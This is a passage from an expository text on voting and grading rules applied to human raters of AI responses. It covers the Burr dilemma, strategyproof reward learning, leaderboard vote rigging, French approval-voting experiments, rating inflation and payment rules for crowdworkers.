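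The rules also differ in how much exaggeration it takes to defeat B. Once all of A's supporters have given B the lowest mark, C wins on the mean if at least two of C's supporters do the same, and on the median if at least ten do. On approval, A wins if at least 21 do. B is therefore hardest to defeat under approval, but this order depends on the margins in this profile.

### The Burr dilemma

*The Burr dilemma in approval voting* (Nagel, 2007) describes a situation in which two candidates with the same supporters each have an incentive to undermine the other. Nagel named it after the US presidential election of 1800, when each elector cast two equal votes. He regards that system as a variant of approval voting. Thomas Jefferson and his running mate, Aaron Burr, tied with 73 votes each because their party's electors had voted for both. Nagel argues that the tie resulted more from a strategic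 tension built into approval voting than from a miscalculation.

The profile shows how this works if A's supporters approve only A. The other 60 raters prefer both B and C to A but disagree about which of the two is better.

| | B's supporters approve B and C | B's supporters approve only B |
|---|---|---|
| **C's supporters approve B and C** | B and C tie with 60 | B wins, 60 to 40 over A |
| **C's supporters approve only C** | C wins, 60 to 40 over A | A wins with 40 |

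This is the game of Chicken. Each group gets its favourite if it alone withholds support from the other's favourite, but if both withhold it, they get A, which all 60 graded 0. Nagel worries about a spiral of retaliation, in which supporters of each candidate stop approving the other until approval ballots work like plurality ballots.

The danger depends on what A's supporters do. If they also approve B, as they would at a threshold of 3, B has 65 votes even when B's and C's supporters approve only their favourites. If they approve A alone, A wins only if at least 21 of C's 35 supporters and 21 of B's 25 supporters withhold their second approval.

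*Approval voting in the first four USA presidential elections* disputes the historical parallel, arguing that a limit of two votes per elector is not true approval voting. Smith and Smith, who favour graded ballots under the mean rule, add that Jefferson and Burr both finished ahead of their opponents in 1800, so that election did not produce the mutual defeat that Nagel fears. They accept that such a defeat could happen and suggest Portugal's 1986 presidential election as a plausible case.

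Their remedy is to let voters express a slight preference, for instance by giving one candidate 99 and the other 97. In the profile, if A's supporters give both rivals a 0 and the other 60 raters give their favourite a 5 and their second choice a 4, C wins with a mean of 2.75 against 2.65 for B and 2.00 for A. But if B's supporters then lower C to a 3, B wins, which gives C's supporters a reason to lower B in turn. Graded ballots let each group lower the other's favourite by small amounts, with less risk of electing A, but they don't remove the incentive to do so.

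A more general reply is that retaliation limits itself. As B and C lose support, A becomes more likely to win, which gives their supporters a reason to approve both again. *One Person Many Votes* (2008) analyses strategic voters in a divided majority and finds that approval produces the outcome they would reach with full information and perfect coordination, as long as not too many of them have opposite preferences. Plurality and two-round voting don't have this property. The finding concerns voters who respond to the chances of a close contest, so it is weaker evidence about raters who don't know what anyone else is doing.

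Nagel suggests that researchers look more closely at instant runoff, but instant runoff also gives voters reasons to misreport. In the profile, it eliminates B first and elects C. If eight of A's supporters put B first, it eliminates A instead and B beats C by 65 to 35, a result A's supporters prefer to C winning. Smith and Smith argue that this kind of desertion is a more common problem than the Burr dilemma, although they admit that they have too few examples for a statistically significant conclusion. *Voter Coordination in Elections* objects instead that voters tend to rank honestly under instant runoff because it is complicated, so it can miss the Condorcet winner, as it does with the honest ballots here.

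The Burr dilemma matters for AI raters mainly if somebody organises them. Nobody campaigns for a response to a prompt, and separate raters have no leaders to tell them when to withhold an approval.

### Why the median resists exaggeration on one item

Suppose five raters grade a response 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5, and each wants the final grade to be as close as possible to her own. If the final grade is the median, it is 4. The rater who gave a 2 wants a lower final grade, but changing her 2 to a 0 has no effect because she is already below the median. She can move the median only by giving a grade above 4, which would raise it. If the final grade is the mean, changing her 2 to a 0 lowers it from 3.4 to 3.0, closer to the 2 she wants.

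The median is therefore strategyproof for a single item if raters care only about how close the final grade is to their own. That condition usually fails when raters are choosing among several responses. A rater who thinks B deserves a 3 may still want B's final grade to be 0 so that a response she prefers can win.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
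| Y | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Y wins, although rater 1 prefers X. If she lowers her grade for Y from 3 to 0, Y's median falls to 1 and X wins.

The median still gives a rater less power than the mean does. Suppose she prefers X, but Y has the higher median. She can raise X's median only if her honest grade for X is no higher than that median, and she can lower Y's only if her honest grade for Y is at least as high as Y's median. She can't do both, because her honest grade for Y would then be higher than her grade for X. Under the mean, she can do both unless her honest grades are already at the ends of the scale.

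### Strategyproof reward learning

When raters compare only a single pair of responses, a rater always does best by choosing the one she prefers. This changes when a developer fits one reward model to choices from several pairs, because the scores then follow the Borda count. In the earlier example, where 60 raters rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A, B wins with 70% support to A's 60%. But the 60 can make A win by lying about a pair that doesn't include A. If they choose C whenever they see it paired with B, B's support falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, while A's stays at 60%.

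*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists robustness to this kind of manipulation as an unsolved problem for systems that learn how to combine preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines what a developer would have to give up to prevent such manipulation.

In the model, *k* raters each judge *n* pairs of responses that the developer chose in advance. Each response has *d* numerical features, and a rater's reward for a response is a weighted sum of those features. She makes her choices according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using either her true weights or false ones. The developer knows which rater made each choice and wants a policy (a way of choosing responses) that maximises the raters' average reward. A method is strategyproof if a rater's expected reward is highest when she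 uses her true weights, whatever data the others supply.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show with small examples that two existing methods fail this test. In one example, whose two features we will call brevity and warmth, rater 1 cares only about brevity and rater 2 only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, while B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. A's total reward is 1 and B's is 0.75, so a method that maximises the total chooses A. But if rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth, giving it a weight of −1, A's total falls to 0.5 and the method chooses B, which raises rater 1's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75.

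In a more extreme example, one dishonest rater pushes the average reward from near its maximum to almost zero by claiming a strong taste for a feature that nobody cares about. This works because the other raters' preferences are so weak that her claim outweighs all of them together. The developer could block this attack by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, but would then lose any information about who really cares more.

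#### The cost of ruling out manipulation

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average reward in the worst case. More data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the raters' incentives and not from errors in estimating their preferences.

The proof uses Gibbard's theorems. If every response has a feature of its own, raters can have any ranking of the responses. A strategyproof method must then follow a single rater, choose between only two responses, or pick by lottery among such rules. In the worst case for a lottery, each rater has a different favourite, and everyone likes one other response almost as much. That response would give all *k* raters nearly their full reward, but random dictatorship never chooses it because it is nobody's favourite. In the 100-rater profile, B is a milder example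 of such a compromise, and random dictatorship achieves 70% of the best mean grade.

#### The pessimistic median

To avoid this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem to cases where the developer can set the average level of each feature independently, so that making responses shorter, for example, never makes them less warm. The best policy then sets a feature as high as possible if its weight is positive and as low as possible if its weight is negative. For each feature, raters are in effect voting between high and low, and majority vote is strategyproof for two alternatives.

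Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps.

1. Estimate each rater's weights from her own choices by maximum likelihood.
2. Find the range of weights that is plausible for each rater, given the amount of data.
3. Take the median weight for each feature across raters, for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the policy with the highest reward under the least favourable of these medians.

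The last step makes the method pessimistic, which protects the developer from choosing a policy that looks good only because there is little data about it. If the developer knew the weights that raters were reporting exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof. With limited data, estimation errors can change the sign of a median, so a rater may gain a little by misreporting. Leaving out constants and logarithms, her gain is at most

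κ√(d/n),

where κ is larger when her comparisons tell the developer less about the policies it might choose. Four times as many comparisons per rater would halve this limit.

If all raters are honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about

√(d/k) + κ\*k√(d/n),

where κ\* is a similar measure for the best policy alone. The same limit applies if raters instead use any strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. The second term grows with the number of raters. If a developer doubles *k*, each rater must judge four times as many pairs to keep that term the same, so the total number of judgements rises eightfold.

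The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and the proof assumes that the gap between them shrinks as the number of raters grows. That is true if the raters' weights are symmetrically distributed, but not if they are skewed. Suppose 60% of raters give warmth a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 4. The average is 1 and the median is −1, however many raters there are. The algorithm would make responses as cold as possible, although warm responses would have a higher average reward. The claim that the method approaches the best policy as data and raters increase therefore needs a stronger assumption than the one in the proof.

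The independence of features is also a strong assumption, because real responses involve trade-offs, such as between brevity and detail. In the example with A and B, the developer could not choose a response as brief as B and as warm as A. The method also needs rater IDs and enough comparisons from each rater to estimate her weights separately.

#### Voting on each pair separately

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary pooled training. They also assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, but leave aside the problem of estimating the weights. They prove that a method is strategyproof if it settles each pair of responses by a separate vote in which extra support never hurts a response. As raters' choices become fully consistent, standard RLHF approaches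 a method of this kind.

This doesn't contradict the Borda example, because the two cases use the reward model differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a system that chooses between two responses at random, with a higher probability for the one with the higher score. They also assume that the pairs it is given in use are distributed like those in training. In the Borda example, the developer picks the response with the highest score of all, so an answer about B and C can affect whether A wins.

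Strategyproof voting on each pair ignores how strongly raters feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can therefore lose almost all of the achievable benefit when a small group cares intensely about something and most people have a weak preference the other way. The loss was limited on four datasets of real human choices, covering kidney allocation, food donations, language model responses and trolley problems, because the raters' preferences didn't have this structure.

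A developer could also tolerate some manipulation and try to limit it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a method under which a group that wants its favourite response to be as likely as possible does best to name that favourite honestly. The group may still gain by misreporting its other preferences, but the method limits that gain.

### Coordinated votes on model leaderboards

Public leaderboards give some raters a stake in the result, because rankings affect which models people use and how much their developers earn. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a user enters a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to combine these choices into a ranking.

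Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found in simulations that a few hundred dishonest votes could improve a model's rank on a leaderboard with about 1.7 million past votes. Even votes on pairs that exclude the model can help it, because they change its rivals' scores. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, trace this weakness to the Borda count and found that choosing prompts selectively and adding other models to the leaderboard can also change the ranking. Each type of manipulation could raise a model by up to 15 or 20 places, and combining them could raise it by up to 45. The tests of dishonest voting added up to 10,000 votes to a dataset of about 100,000.

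Both studies used past votes to test what could happen, so they aren't evidence that anyone has manipulated a leaderboard. In a note in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Chatbot Arena said it knew of no such attempts. This is weak reassurance, since successful manipulation might go unnoticed.

A small change in score can also cause a large change in rank if many models have similar scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the order of the top models. So some of the sensitivity to dishonest votes comes from ranking models that the honest votes barely separate. Showing these models as tied would make small differences in score less misleading and give people less reason to manipulate the scores.

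## What voters and platform users do with approval and graded ballots

Much of the evidence on how people fill in approval and graded ballots comes from France. At presidential elections since 2002, researchers have invited voters who had just cast their official ballot to fill in a second, unofficial one nearby. On the official ballot, each voter names one candidate, and the top two go to a runoff if nobody has a majority. Researchers can therefore compare how the same people fill in different ballots on the same day, although the second ballot doesn't affect who wins.

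### Approval ballots in 2002

The first large experiment took place in the village of Gy-les-Nonains and at five polling stations in Orsay, a town near Paris. A week beforehand, Laslier and Van der Straeten (2003) sent every registered voter a letter explaining approval voting. Laslier (2009) reports in *Lessons From In Situ Experiments during French Elections* that 2,597 of the 3,346 voters at these stations (78%) took part. Participants approved an average of 3.15 of the 16 candidates. Only 11% approved exactly one, and 1% approved nobody.

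The researchers wanted to estimate how the whole country would have voted, but the ballots were anonymous, so they could not match a person's approvals to her official vote. They assumed each voter had officially voted for one of the candidates she approved, with probability proportional to a number they estimated for each candidate. Jacques Chirac's number was 1 and François Bayrou's was 0.49, so a voter who approved only those two would have voted for Chirac with probability 1/1.49, or 67%. The table gives their national estimates for the four leading candidates.

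| | Official vote | Estimated approval |
|---|---|---|
| Jacques Chirac (conservative) | 19.9% (1st) | 36.7% (1st) |
| Jean-Marie Le Pen (far right) | 16.9% (2nd) | 25.1% (4th) |
| Lionel Jospin (socialist) | 16.2% (3rd) | 32.9% (2nd) |
| François Bayrou (centrist) | 6.8% (4th) | 27.1% (3rd) |

Le Pen's second place in the official vote put him in the runoff and shocked the country. These estimates suggest that approval ballots would have put him third or fourth. But they extrapolate from six polling stations to the whole country, and the volunteers were not typical voters. At one Orsay station, 88 people voted for Le Pen in the official election, but only 63 approved him on the experimental ballot. At least 25 of his voters must have skipped the experiment or taken part without approving him. Laslier calls the correction for this bias "far from being totally satisfactory".

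The best data come from Gy, where 92% of voters took part. Bayrou received more than three approvals there for each official vote, compared with 1.8 for Chirac and 1.6 for Le Pen. This supports the claim that approval ballots help a centrist more than a divisive candidate. However, Le Pen tied with Chirac in the village's official vote and still came second on approvals, so his fall to fourth place nationally is less certain.

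A developer who assigns responses to paid raters avoids this kind of self-selection. It can return if raters are allowed to skip tasks, because they may skip those on topics they dislike.

### Verbal grades in 2007

Balinski and Laraki tested their median rule at three Orsay polling stations in 2007. In *Election by Majority Judgment* (Balinski and Laraki, 2011), they report that 1,752 of 2,360 voters (74%) took part. Each voter graded 12 candidates as Excellent, Very Good, Good, Acceptable, Poor or Reject, and a blank counted as Reject. French schools use all of these grades except Reject.

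Voters gave few high grades. The average ballot had 0.7 grades of Excellent, 1.3 of Very Good and 4.6 of Reject. The Reject figure includes about 0.5 blanks per ballot. About 48% of voters gave nobody an Excellent. These voters evidently did not adjust their grades to give the best available candidate the top one, which would bring back Arrow's problem. But by withholding the top grade, they also lost the median rule's guarantee that a majority's favourite wins.

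Bayrou won the experiment, with Ségolène Royal, the socialist, second and Nicolas Sarkozy, the conservative, third. In the official vote at the same stations, Bayrou came third. All three had a median of Good, so a tie-break that compares how many grades lie above and below the median set the order. With only six grades, such ties are likely whenever candidates are close. Scoring the grades from 5 down to 0 and taking the mean gives the same order (3.0, 2.8 and 2.5), so the result of the tie-break was not arbitrary here.

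The grades also show that the winner can depend on which grades count as approval. If only Excellent counted, Sarkozy would have come first with 19%, ahead of Royal with 17% and Bayrou with 14%. If Very Good also counted, the order would have been reversed, with Bayrou at 44% and Royal slightly ahead of Sarkozy, both at 39%.

A third of voters gave their highest grade to more than one candidate. Balinski and Laraki conclude that many voters have no single favourite. A short scale could also produce such ties, by hiding slight preferences between two candidates who both deserve an Excellent. But about two-thirds of the ties were at Very Good or Good, where the voter could have separated the candidates by using a higher grade but chose not to. These voters either had no preference or thought that neither candidate deserved the higher grade, and a plurality ballot would have made them pick one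 anyway.

Participants' grades fit the official results fairly well. They implied that Royal would beat Sarkozy at these stations with 52.3% of the vote, and she won 51.3% in the runoff two weeks later. The grades fit less well for small parties. If each voter had officially chosen the candidate she graded highest, six minor left-wing and green candidates would have had 13.8% of the vote together, but they got 7.5%. Balinski and Laraki attribute the gap to voters who chose a stronger candidate over their favourite. That is plausible, although the estimate mostly splits tied top grades evenly, and some voters with a tie may have slightly preferred the stronger candidate.

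### Negative grades and long scales

*Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2014) reports a 2012 comparison of several numerical scales under the mean rule. At five polling stations, 2,340 of 4,319 voters filled in an approval ballot and a graded one. The graded ballot's scale was 0 to 2 in Saint-Etienne, −1 to 1 in Louvigny and 0 to 20 in Strasbourg.

The sample was again unrepresentative. Of the participants who disclosed their official vote, 41% had chosen the socialist François Hollande, compared with 33% of all voters at these stations and 29% nationally. The researchers used only the 1,294 ballots with a usable answer and weighted them to match the national result. Some weights are large. In *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017), each Strasbourg participant who had voted for Marine Le Pen, the far-right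 candidate, counts as 4.67 people. The weighting works only if the Le Pen voters who took part graded candidates as those who did not take part would have.

After weighting, voters approved 2.58 of the ten candidates on average. Hollande came first on every type of ballot, as in the official result, with approval from 49% of voters. Le Pen fell from third place to fifth on approvals, with 27%, behind Bayrou and the left-winger Jean-Luc Mélenchon, who each had 39%. The researchers call candidates like her "exclusive", because some voters like them very much and most of the rest reject them. "Inclusive" candidates like Bayrou have milder support from more people.

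Grades differed between the scales 0, 1, 2 and −1, 0, 1, even though both have three equally spaced grades. After adding 1 to every grade on the second scale to make the results comparable, the average was 0.82, compared with 0.56 on the first. Le Pen came fifth on the first scale but eighth on the second, behind three minor candidates. The green candidate, Eva Joly, got the top grade from 8% of voters on the first scale and 20% on the second.

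Part of the difference arises because the researchers counted every blank as a 0, which is the lowest grade on one scale and the middle grade on the other. Suppose only 20 of 100 voters know a minor candidate, and 15 of them give him the top grade and five the bottom one. All 100 know a major candidate, and 40 give her the top grade and 60 the bottom one. The table gives each candidate's mean, with the bottom grade counted as 0 and the top as 2.

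| How blanks count | Minor candidate | Major candidate |
|---|---|---|
| As the lowest grade | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| As the middle grade | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Not at all | 1.50 | 0.80 |

Little-known candidates tend to be known mainly by their supporters, so they can win on those supporters' grades unless a blank counts as the lowest grade. Laslier rejects leaving blanks out for this reason. A pilot test in 2002 also suggested that a blank and a zero mean different things to voters. Many participants gave some candidates a 0 and left others blank, although the instructions said that both counted the same.

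Blanks can't explain why more voters gave Joly the top grade. Baujard and colleagues think voters saw the only positive grade as the only way to show support, and that many were reluctant to give a negative grade. To support this, they compared each voter's approval and graded ballots. On the −1 to 1 scale, 73% of voters approved only candidates they had given the top grade. On the 0 to 2 scale, more than half also approved candidates they had given the middle grade. But each scale was used in a different town, and weighting by official vote may not remove every difference between towns.

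Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020) dealt with both problems in a further experiment in 2017, reported in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*. They randomly assigned different scales to people at the same polling station and always counted a blank as the lowest grade. The experiment had 1,016 participants in Strasbourg and 661 in Hérouville. Negative grades still helped minor candidates and hurt major ones, which makes it much more likely that the labels themselves cause the effect.

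Paid raters may also hesitate to give a response a negative grade, since the reluctance doesn't depend on having a stake in the result. The advantage for unknown candidates is less likely to appear in response ratings, because a rater has normally read every response she grades. It could still appear when she can't assess a response, such as code in a language she doesn't know. A "can't judge" option would separate those cases from middling grades.

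The number of grades seems to matter less than their labels. When Baujard and colleagues merged the 21 grades used in Strasbourg into three bands, the low, middle and high bands held 60%, 23% and 17% of all grades, compared with 61%, 22% and 17% on the 0 to 2 scale. The match was looser for individual candidates. Le Pen got a high grade from 27% of voters on the short scale and 19% on the long one, but the researchers' test did not find her grades significantly different. Because the test did not detect a difference despite this eight-point gap, it is weak evidence that the length of the scale has no effect.

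Voters did not use most of the 21-grade scale's precision. About two-thirds of all grades were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20. The zeros include blanks, but 42% of the nonzero grades were 5, 10, 15 or 20, about twice the share expected if voters had used all nonzero grades equally often. On 8.9% of ballots with the 21-grade scale, the voter gave a higher grade to a candidate she hadn't approved than to one she had, compared with less than 4% on the short scales.

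The short scales had the opposite problem, with too few grades to show some of the distinctions voters made when approving candidates. On almost a third of the consistent ballots with three grades, the voter gave the same grade to a candidate she approved and one she didn't. This happened on 9% of consistent ballots with 21 grades. Baujard and colleagues suggest that nine grades would suit most voters better than 21. There is a good case for a scale between three and 21 grades, but they did not test nine.

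Long scales can also be unfair, according to the 2017 study. If strategic voters use the extremes of the scale and others don't, the strategic voters have more influence on the mean. With approval ballots, everyone who approves only one of two candidates has the same influence on the contest between them. Paid raters who use more of the scale than others also have more influence on the mean, even if they aren't being strategic.

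The French data give little sign that most voters exaggerate. In Strasbourg, more than half of all grades fell strictly between 0 and 20, where exaggerating voters would have put almost none. These ballots could not affect the election, so they are weak evidence of how people would vote when their ballots count. They are better evidence of how paid raters behave, since raters usually have no stake in which response wins.

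### Approval voting in binding elections

Fargo, North Dakota, was the first US city to adopt approval voting. A campaign press release, ReleaseWire's *Approval Voting Officially Makes the Ballot in Fargo ND* (2018), cites a 2015 city commission race in which six candidates ran for one seat and the winner got just under 22% of the vote. In November 2018, 64% of voters backed the change, according to ReleaseWire's *Fargo, ND Becomes First US City to Adopt Approval Voting in Landslide Win* (2018). In the first election under the new system, in June 2020, voters approved an average of about 2.3 of the seven candidates running for two seats. North Dakota banned approval voting in April 2025, which ended its use in Fargo.

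St. Louis, Missouri, adopted approval voting for its primaries in November 2020. The two candidates with the most approvals advance to a general election. In the 2021 mayoral primary, the four candidates received approvals from 57%, 46%, 39% and 14% of voters, an average of 1.56 approvals per ballot. In 2025, the average was about 1.4, again with four candidates. Missouri voters banned approval voting and ranked ballots in November 2024, but the ban exempted St. Louis's existing system.

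The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society with several hundred thousand members, adopted approval voting in 1987 and dropped it in 2002. Its executive director told Brams that few members were using it, presumably meaning that few voted for more than one candidate.

The next table compares the number of approvals in the French experiments and in St. Louis. The 2007 figures come from *Large experimental studies comparing 4 different voting systems in France 2007*, a page on a website that campaigns for graded ballots. The 2007 average includes the 120 voters who approved nobody.

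| | Candidates | Ballots | Approvals per ballot | Approved exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2002 | 16 | 2,587 | 3.15 | 11% |
| France, 2007 | 12 | 2,813 | 2.23 | 26% |
| France, 2012 (weighted) | 10 | 1,294 | 2.58 | not reported |
| St. Louis, 2021 | 4 | about 44,500 | 1.56 | at least about 44% |

The St. Louis minimum follows from the average. If everyone who marked more than one candidate had marked exactly two, 44% must have marked one. If some marked three or four, the share who marked one would be higher. (This ignores blank ballots, which would lower the minimum.)

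The average number of approvals is a poor measure of how generous voters are, because it depends on how many candidates are on the ballot. Voters in St. Louis approved 39% of the candidates on their ballot, while those in the 2002 experiment approved only 20%. Raters who see two or three responses will likewise often approve just one, even if they are fairly lenient.

### What a single mark means

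A voter may mark only one candidate on an approval ballot because she likes only one, has a strict threshold for approval, or is used to choosing one, as the official French ballot requires. She may also be voting strategically, withholding approval from her second choice to protect her first, and critics of approval voting often treat ballots with one mark as a sign of this.

The French experiments show that ballots with only one mark can be common even when voters have nothing to gain by withholding approval. The approval ballots couldn't affect the result in either 2002 or 2007, yet the share with one mark rose from 11% to 26%. The cause of the rise is unclear because the experiments took place in different towns with different candidates.

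Voters with a single favourite usually approve more than one candidate. About two-thirds of voters at Orsay in 2007 graded one candidate above all the others, but only 26% of voters in that year's approval experiment, held in other towns, approved just one. Voters also don't always approve the candidates closest to their favourite. *What approval voting reveals about the preferences of French voters* finds that many participants in 2012 approved candidates on both the left and the right but none in between.

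Collecting grades alongside approvals helps show why a voter approved only one candidate. Suppose a voter approves only A and grades A 5. If she grades B 1, she probably approves only A because she likes only A. If she grades B 4, she likes B too but has withheld approval, either because her threshold is strict or because she wants to help A win.

A researcher could distinguish the last two explanations by comparing voters who give the same grades but whose second choices have different chances of winning. A strict threshold should produce the same share of single marks whatever the second choice's chances, while strategy should produce a larger share among voters whose second choice is their favourite's main rival. The St. Louis totals don't include grades, so researchers can't use them to run this test or infer how many single marks were strategic.

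Paid raters are more likely to save effort by marking one good response and ignoring the rest than to vote strategically. Requiring a yes or no for every response would make a missing approval easier to interpret, though a careless rater could still click "no" without reading.

### Ratings from people who choose when to rate

Users of streaming services and online marketplaces produce far more ratings than voters do, but they are unpaid and decide for themselves what to rate. In April 2017, Netflix replaced its five-star scale with a thumbs up or down. Todd Yellin, then a vice-president at the company, told reporters that in a test, users had given 200% more ratings with thumbs than with stars. He also said that people would give a worthy documentary five stars and a silly comedy three, but watch more of the comedy.

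Thumbs ratings can collect more information than star ratings if they attract enough extra responses. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit and a five-star rating at most 2.3 bits, so three thumbs ratings can carry more than one star rating. But these are upper limits, and Netflix reported only how many ratings people gave, not how well the ratings predicted what they would enjoy. In 2022 the company added a double thumbs up for titles that users loved, which restored some of the detail lost when it dropped stars.

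The threefold increase is unlikely to carry over to paid raters. Their employer decides how many responses they judge, so a simpler ballot produces more ratings only if it saves time. Yellin's remark about documentaries is more relevant. A rater asked to grade a response's quality may give a high grade to one that seems worthy, even if she would rather receive a different one, so a developer needs to specify whether the grade should measure worthiness or the rater's own preference.

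On marketplaces where users rate other people, high grades are so common that they carry little information. Zervas, Proserpio and Byers found in 2015 that nearly 95% of Airbnb properties had an average of 4.5 or 5 stars. Some of this could be because guests choose well or leave no rating after a bad stay. Nosko and Tadelis, who studied eBay in the same year, therefore counted a seller's positive ratings as a share of all transactions, so that a buyer's silence counted against the seller. This measure makes sense where satisfied buyers are more likely to leave a rating than dissatisfied ones, but it would penalise a seller whose buyers were just busy.

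Grades can also rise over time without any improvement in quality. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2018) studied a marketplace for hiring freelancers where average public ratings rose by about one star in roughly ten years. They argue that employers dislike harming workers with bad ratings, and that as ratings rise, a four-star rating does more harm, so employers become more reluctant to give one, which pushes the average up further. Employers were more candid when the marketplace also asked for private feedback, and their private answers predicted workers' later performance better than the public ratings did.

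A low grade for an anonymous response from a language model harms nobody, so this pressure should be weak for paid raters. It is stronger when raters review one another's work or grade example answers written by a colleague, particularly if the grades affect that person's pay. The marketplace's experience suggests keeping such grades private.

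## Paying raters to report what they believe

A rater who gets the same pay for every ballot earns most per hour by finishing quickly. If she picks at random on a plurality ballot, a requester who checks her picks against known answers will find many of them wrong. The same check doesn't catch her if she marks every option on an approval ballot, because her marks always include the correct answer. Approval ballots therefore need a payment rule that reduces her pay for extra marks.

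### A payment rule for approval ballots

Shah and colleagues designed such a rule for questions of fact, where exactly one option is correct. The requester mixes in some gold questions, whose answers are already known, and bases the rater's bonus on those alone. The rater can't tell which questions are gold, so she has to treat every question as if it might count. The aim is to get her to mark every option she thinks could be correct and no others.

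No payment rule can get every rater to mark exactly the options she thinks could be correct. Suppose there are two options, and the rule pays 1.00 for marking only the correct one, 0.90 for marking both and nothing for marking only the wrong one. A rater who is certain of A marks only A, as she should, but so does a rater who is 95% sure of A, because she expects 0.95 from marking A alone and only 0.90 from marking both. Raising the payment for two marks to 0.98 would get her to mark both, but not a rater who is 99% sure. The payment for two marks has to stay below 1.00, or the certain rater would have no reason to leave B out, so a rater whose doubt is small enough will always mark A alone.

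Shah and colleagues get round this by assuming that a rater's belief in an option is either zero or above some level ρ, which the requester knows. They cite psychological evidence that people can distinguish only about seven levels of most things. ρ must also be less than 1 divided by the number of options, so that a rater who thinks all the options equally likely still counts each as possible.

Under their rule, a rater who marks only the correct answer on every gold question gets the full bonus. Each extra option she marks on a gold question cuts the bonus by a fraction ρ, and missing the correct answer on any gold question cuts it to zero:

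bonus = full bonus × (1 − ρ)^(extra options), or 0 after any miss.

Suppose ρ is 0.1, there is one gold question, and a rater gives its three options probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05.

| Options marked | Chance of including the correct answer | Share of bonus if included | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely one | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.600 |
| Most likely two | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| All three | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.810 |

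She does best to mark two options. Her belief of 0.05 in the third breaks the assumption, since it is above zero but below ρ. Shah and colleagues prove that such a rater does best to go down her list from the most likely option and mark each one that makes up more than ρ of the total probability marked so far, including its own. The second option makes up 0.35/0.95, or 37%, and the third only 5%. In effect, ρ is an approval threshold that the requester sets through pay. At ρ = 0.04 she would mark all three, for an expected pay of 0.922 against 0.912 for two.

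The rule rewards honest reporting but may give raters little reason to think. In the example, someone who marks all three options without reading the question is guaranteed 81% of the bonus, only 4.5 points less than the careful rater expects. Using more gold questions and more options reduces this payment. With five gold questions, marking everything earns 35% of the bonus if each has three options and 7% if each has six. The payment for marking everything can't be zero, because a rater who has no idea is supposed to do that, and her ballot looks the same as one from someone who didn't read the question.

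Shah and colleagues prove that, under their assumption about beliefs, this rule pays raters who mark everything less than any other rule that makes honest marking the best choice and pays the same for perfect answers. They also prove that, without the assumption, it is the only rule that produces the marking behaviour described above and pays no bonus to a rater who is wrong on every gold question where she ruled something out.

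These results concern what the rule pays and what raters report, not how accurate the resulting labels are. The rule is also severe, since a rater who misses once loses the whole bonus. Raters who dislike risk may therefore mark extra options, and correcting for that requires knowing how they value money. Shah and colleagues describe a gentler rule that adds up points over the gold questions. A rater gets one point for including the correct answer and loses σ for each option she marks. She then does best to mark every option she thinks has a probability above σ of being correct, and a miss loses her only that question's point. But with six options and σ = 0.1, a rater who marks every option earns two-thirds of the maximum bonus, however many gold questions there are.

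### The Mechanical Turk experiments

Shah and colleagues tried the rule on their language, animal and texture tasks, with more than 200 workers on each from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Everyone was guaranteed 10 cents and could earn a bonus. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of four conditions:

- one answer per question, with a fixed amount added for each correct gold answer;
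- one answer or a skip, with a bonus that shrank with each skip and vanished after any error;
- approval ballots with a fixed bonus;
- approval ballots with the new rule.

More than 40% of responses marked two or three options, which the researchers take as a sign that workers understood approval ballots. To see whether the payment rule mattered, they compared how many options workers marked in the two approval conditions and whether those options included the correct answer. The conditions differed significantly on all three tasks, with p-values of 0.0004 for languages, 0.000025 for textures and 0.0062 for animals.

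The test shows that the two conditions differed on this pair of measures, but not that workers under the new rule gave better answers. It also treats every response as a separate observation, although each worker answered many questions, so the p-values are probably too small. Most importantly, the researchers did not test whether the rule made the workers' combined answers more accurate. The experiments show that the rule is workable and that workers didn't object to it. Shah and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and note that workers may need months to get used to a new payment scheme.

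### Gold questions about taste

A requester can look up which language a text is in, but when the question is which of two condolence letters is better, the "known" answer is only the requester's opinion. Paying raters to match that answer rewards them for agreeing with the requester.

Coyne reports that OpenAI, when hiring raters for InstructGPT, generally turned down candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. In an early project, Anthropic instead recruited mainly the most prolific of its Mechanical Turk workers and did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025). OpenAI's approach removes careless raters along with those who have different tastes, while Anthropic's may keep both.

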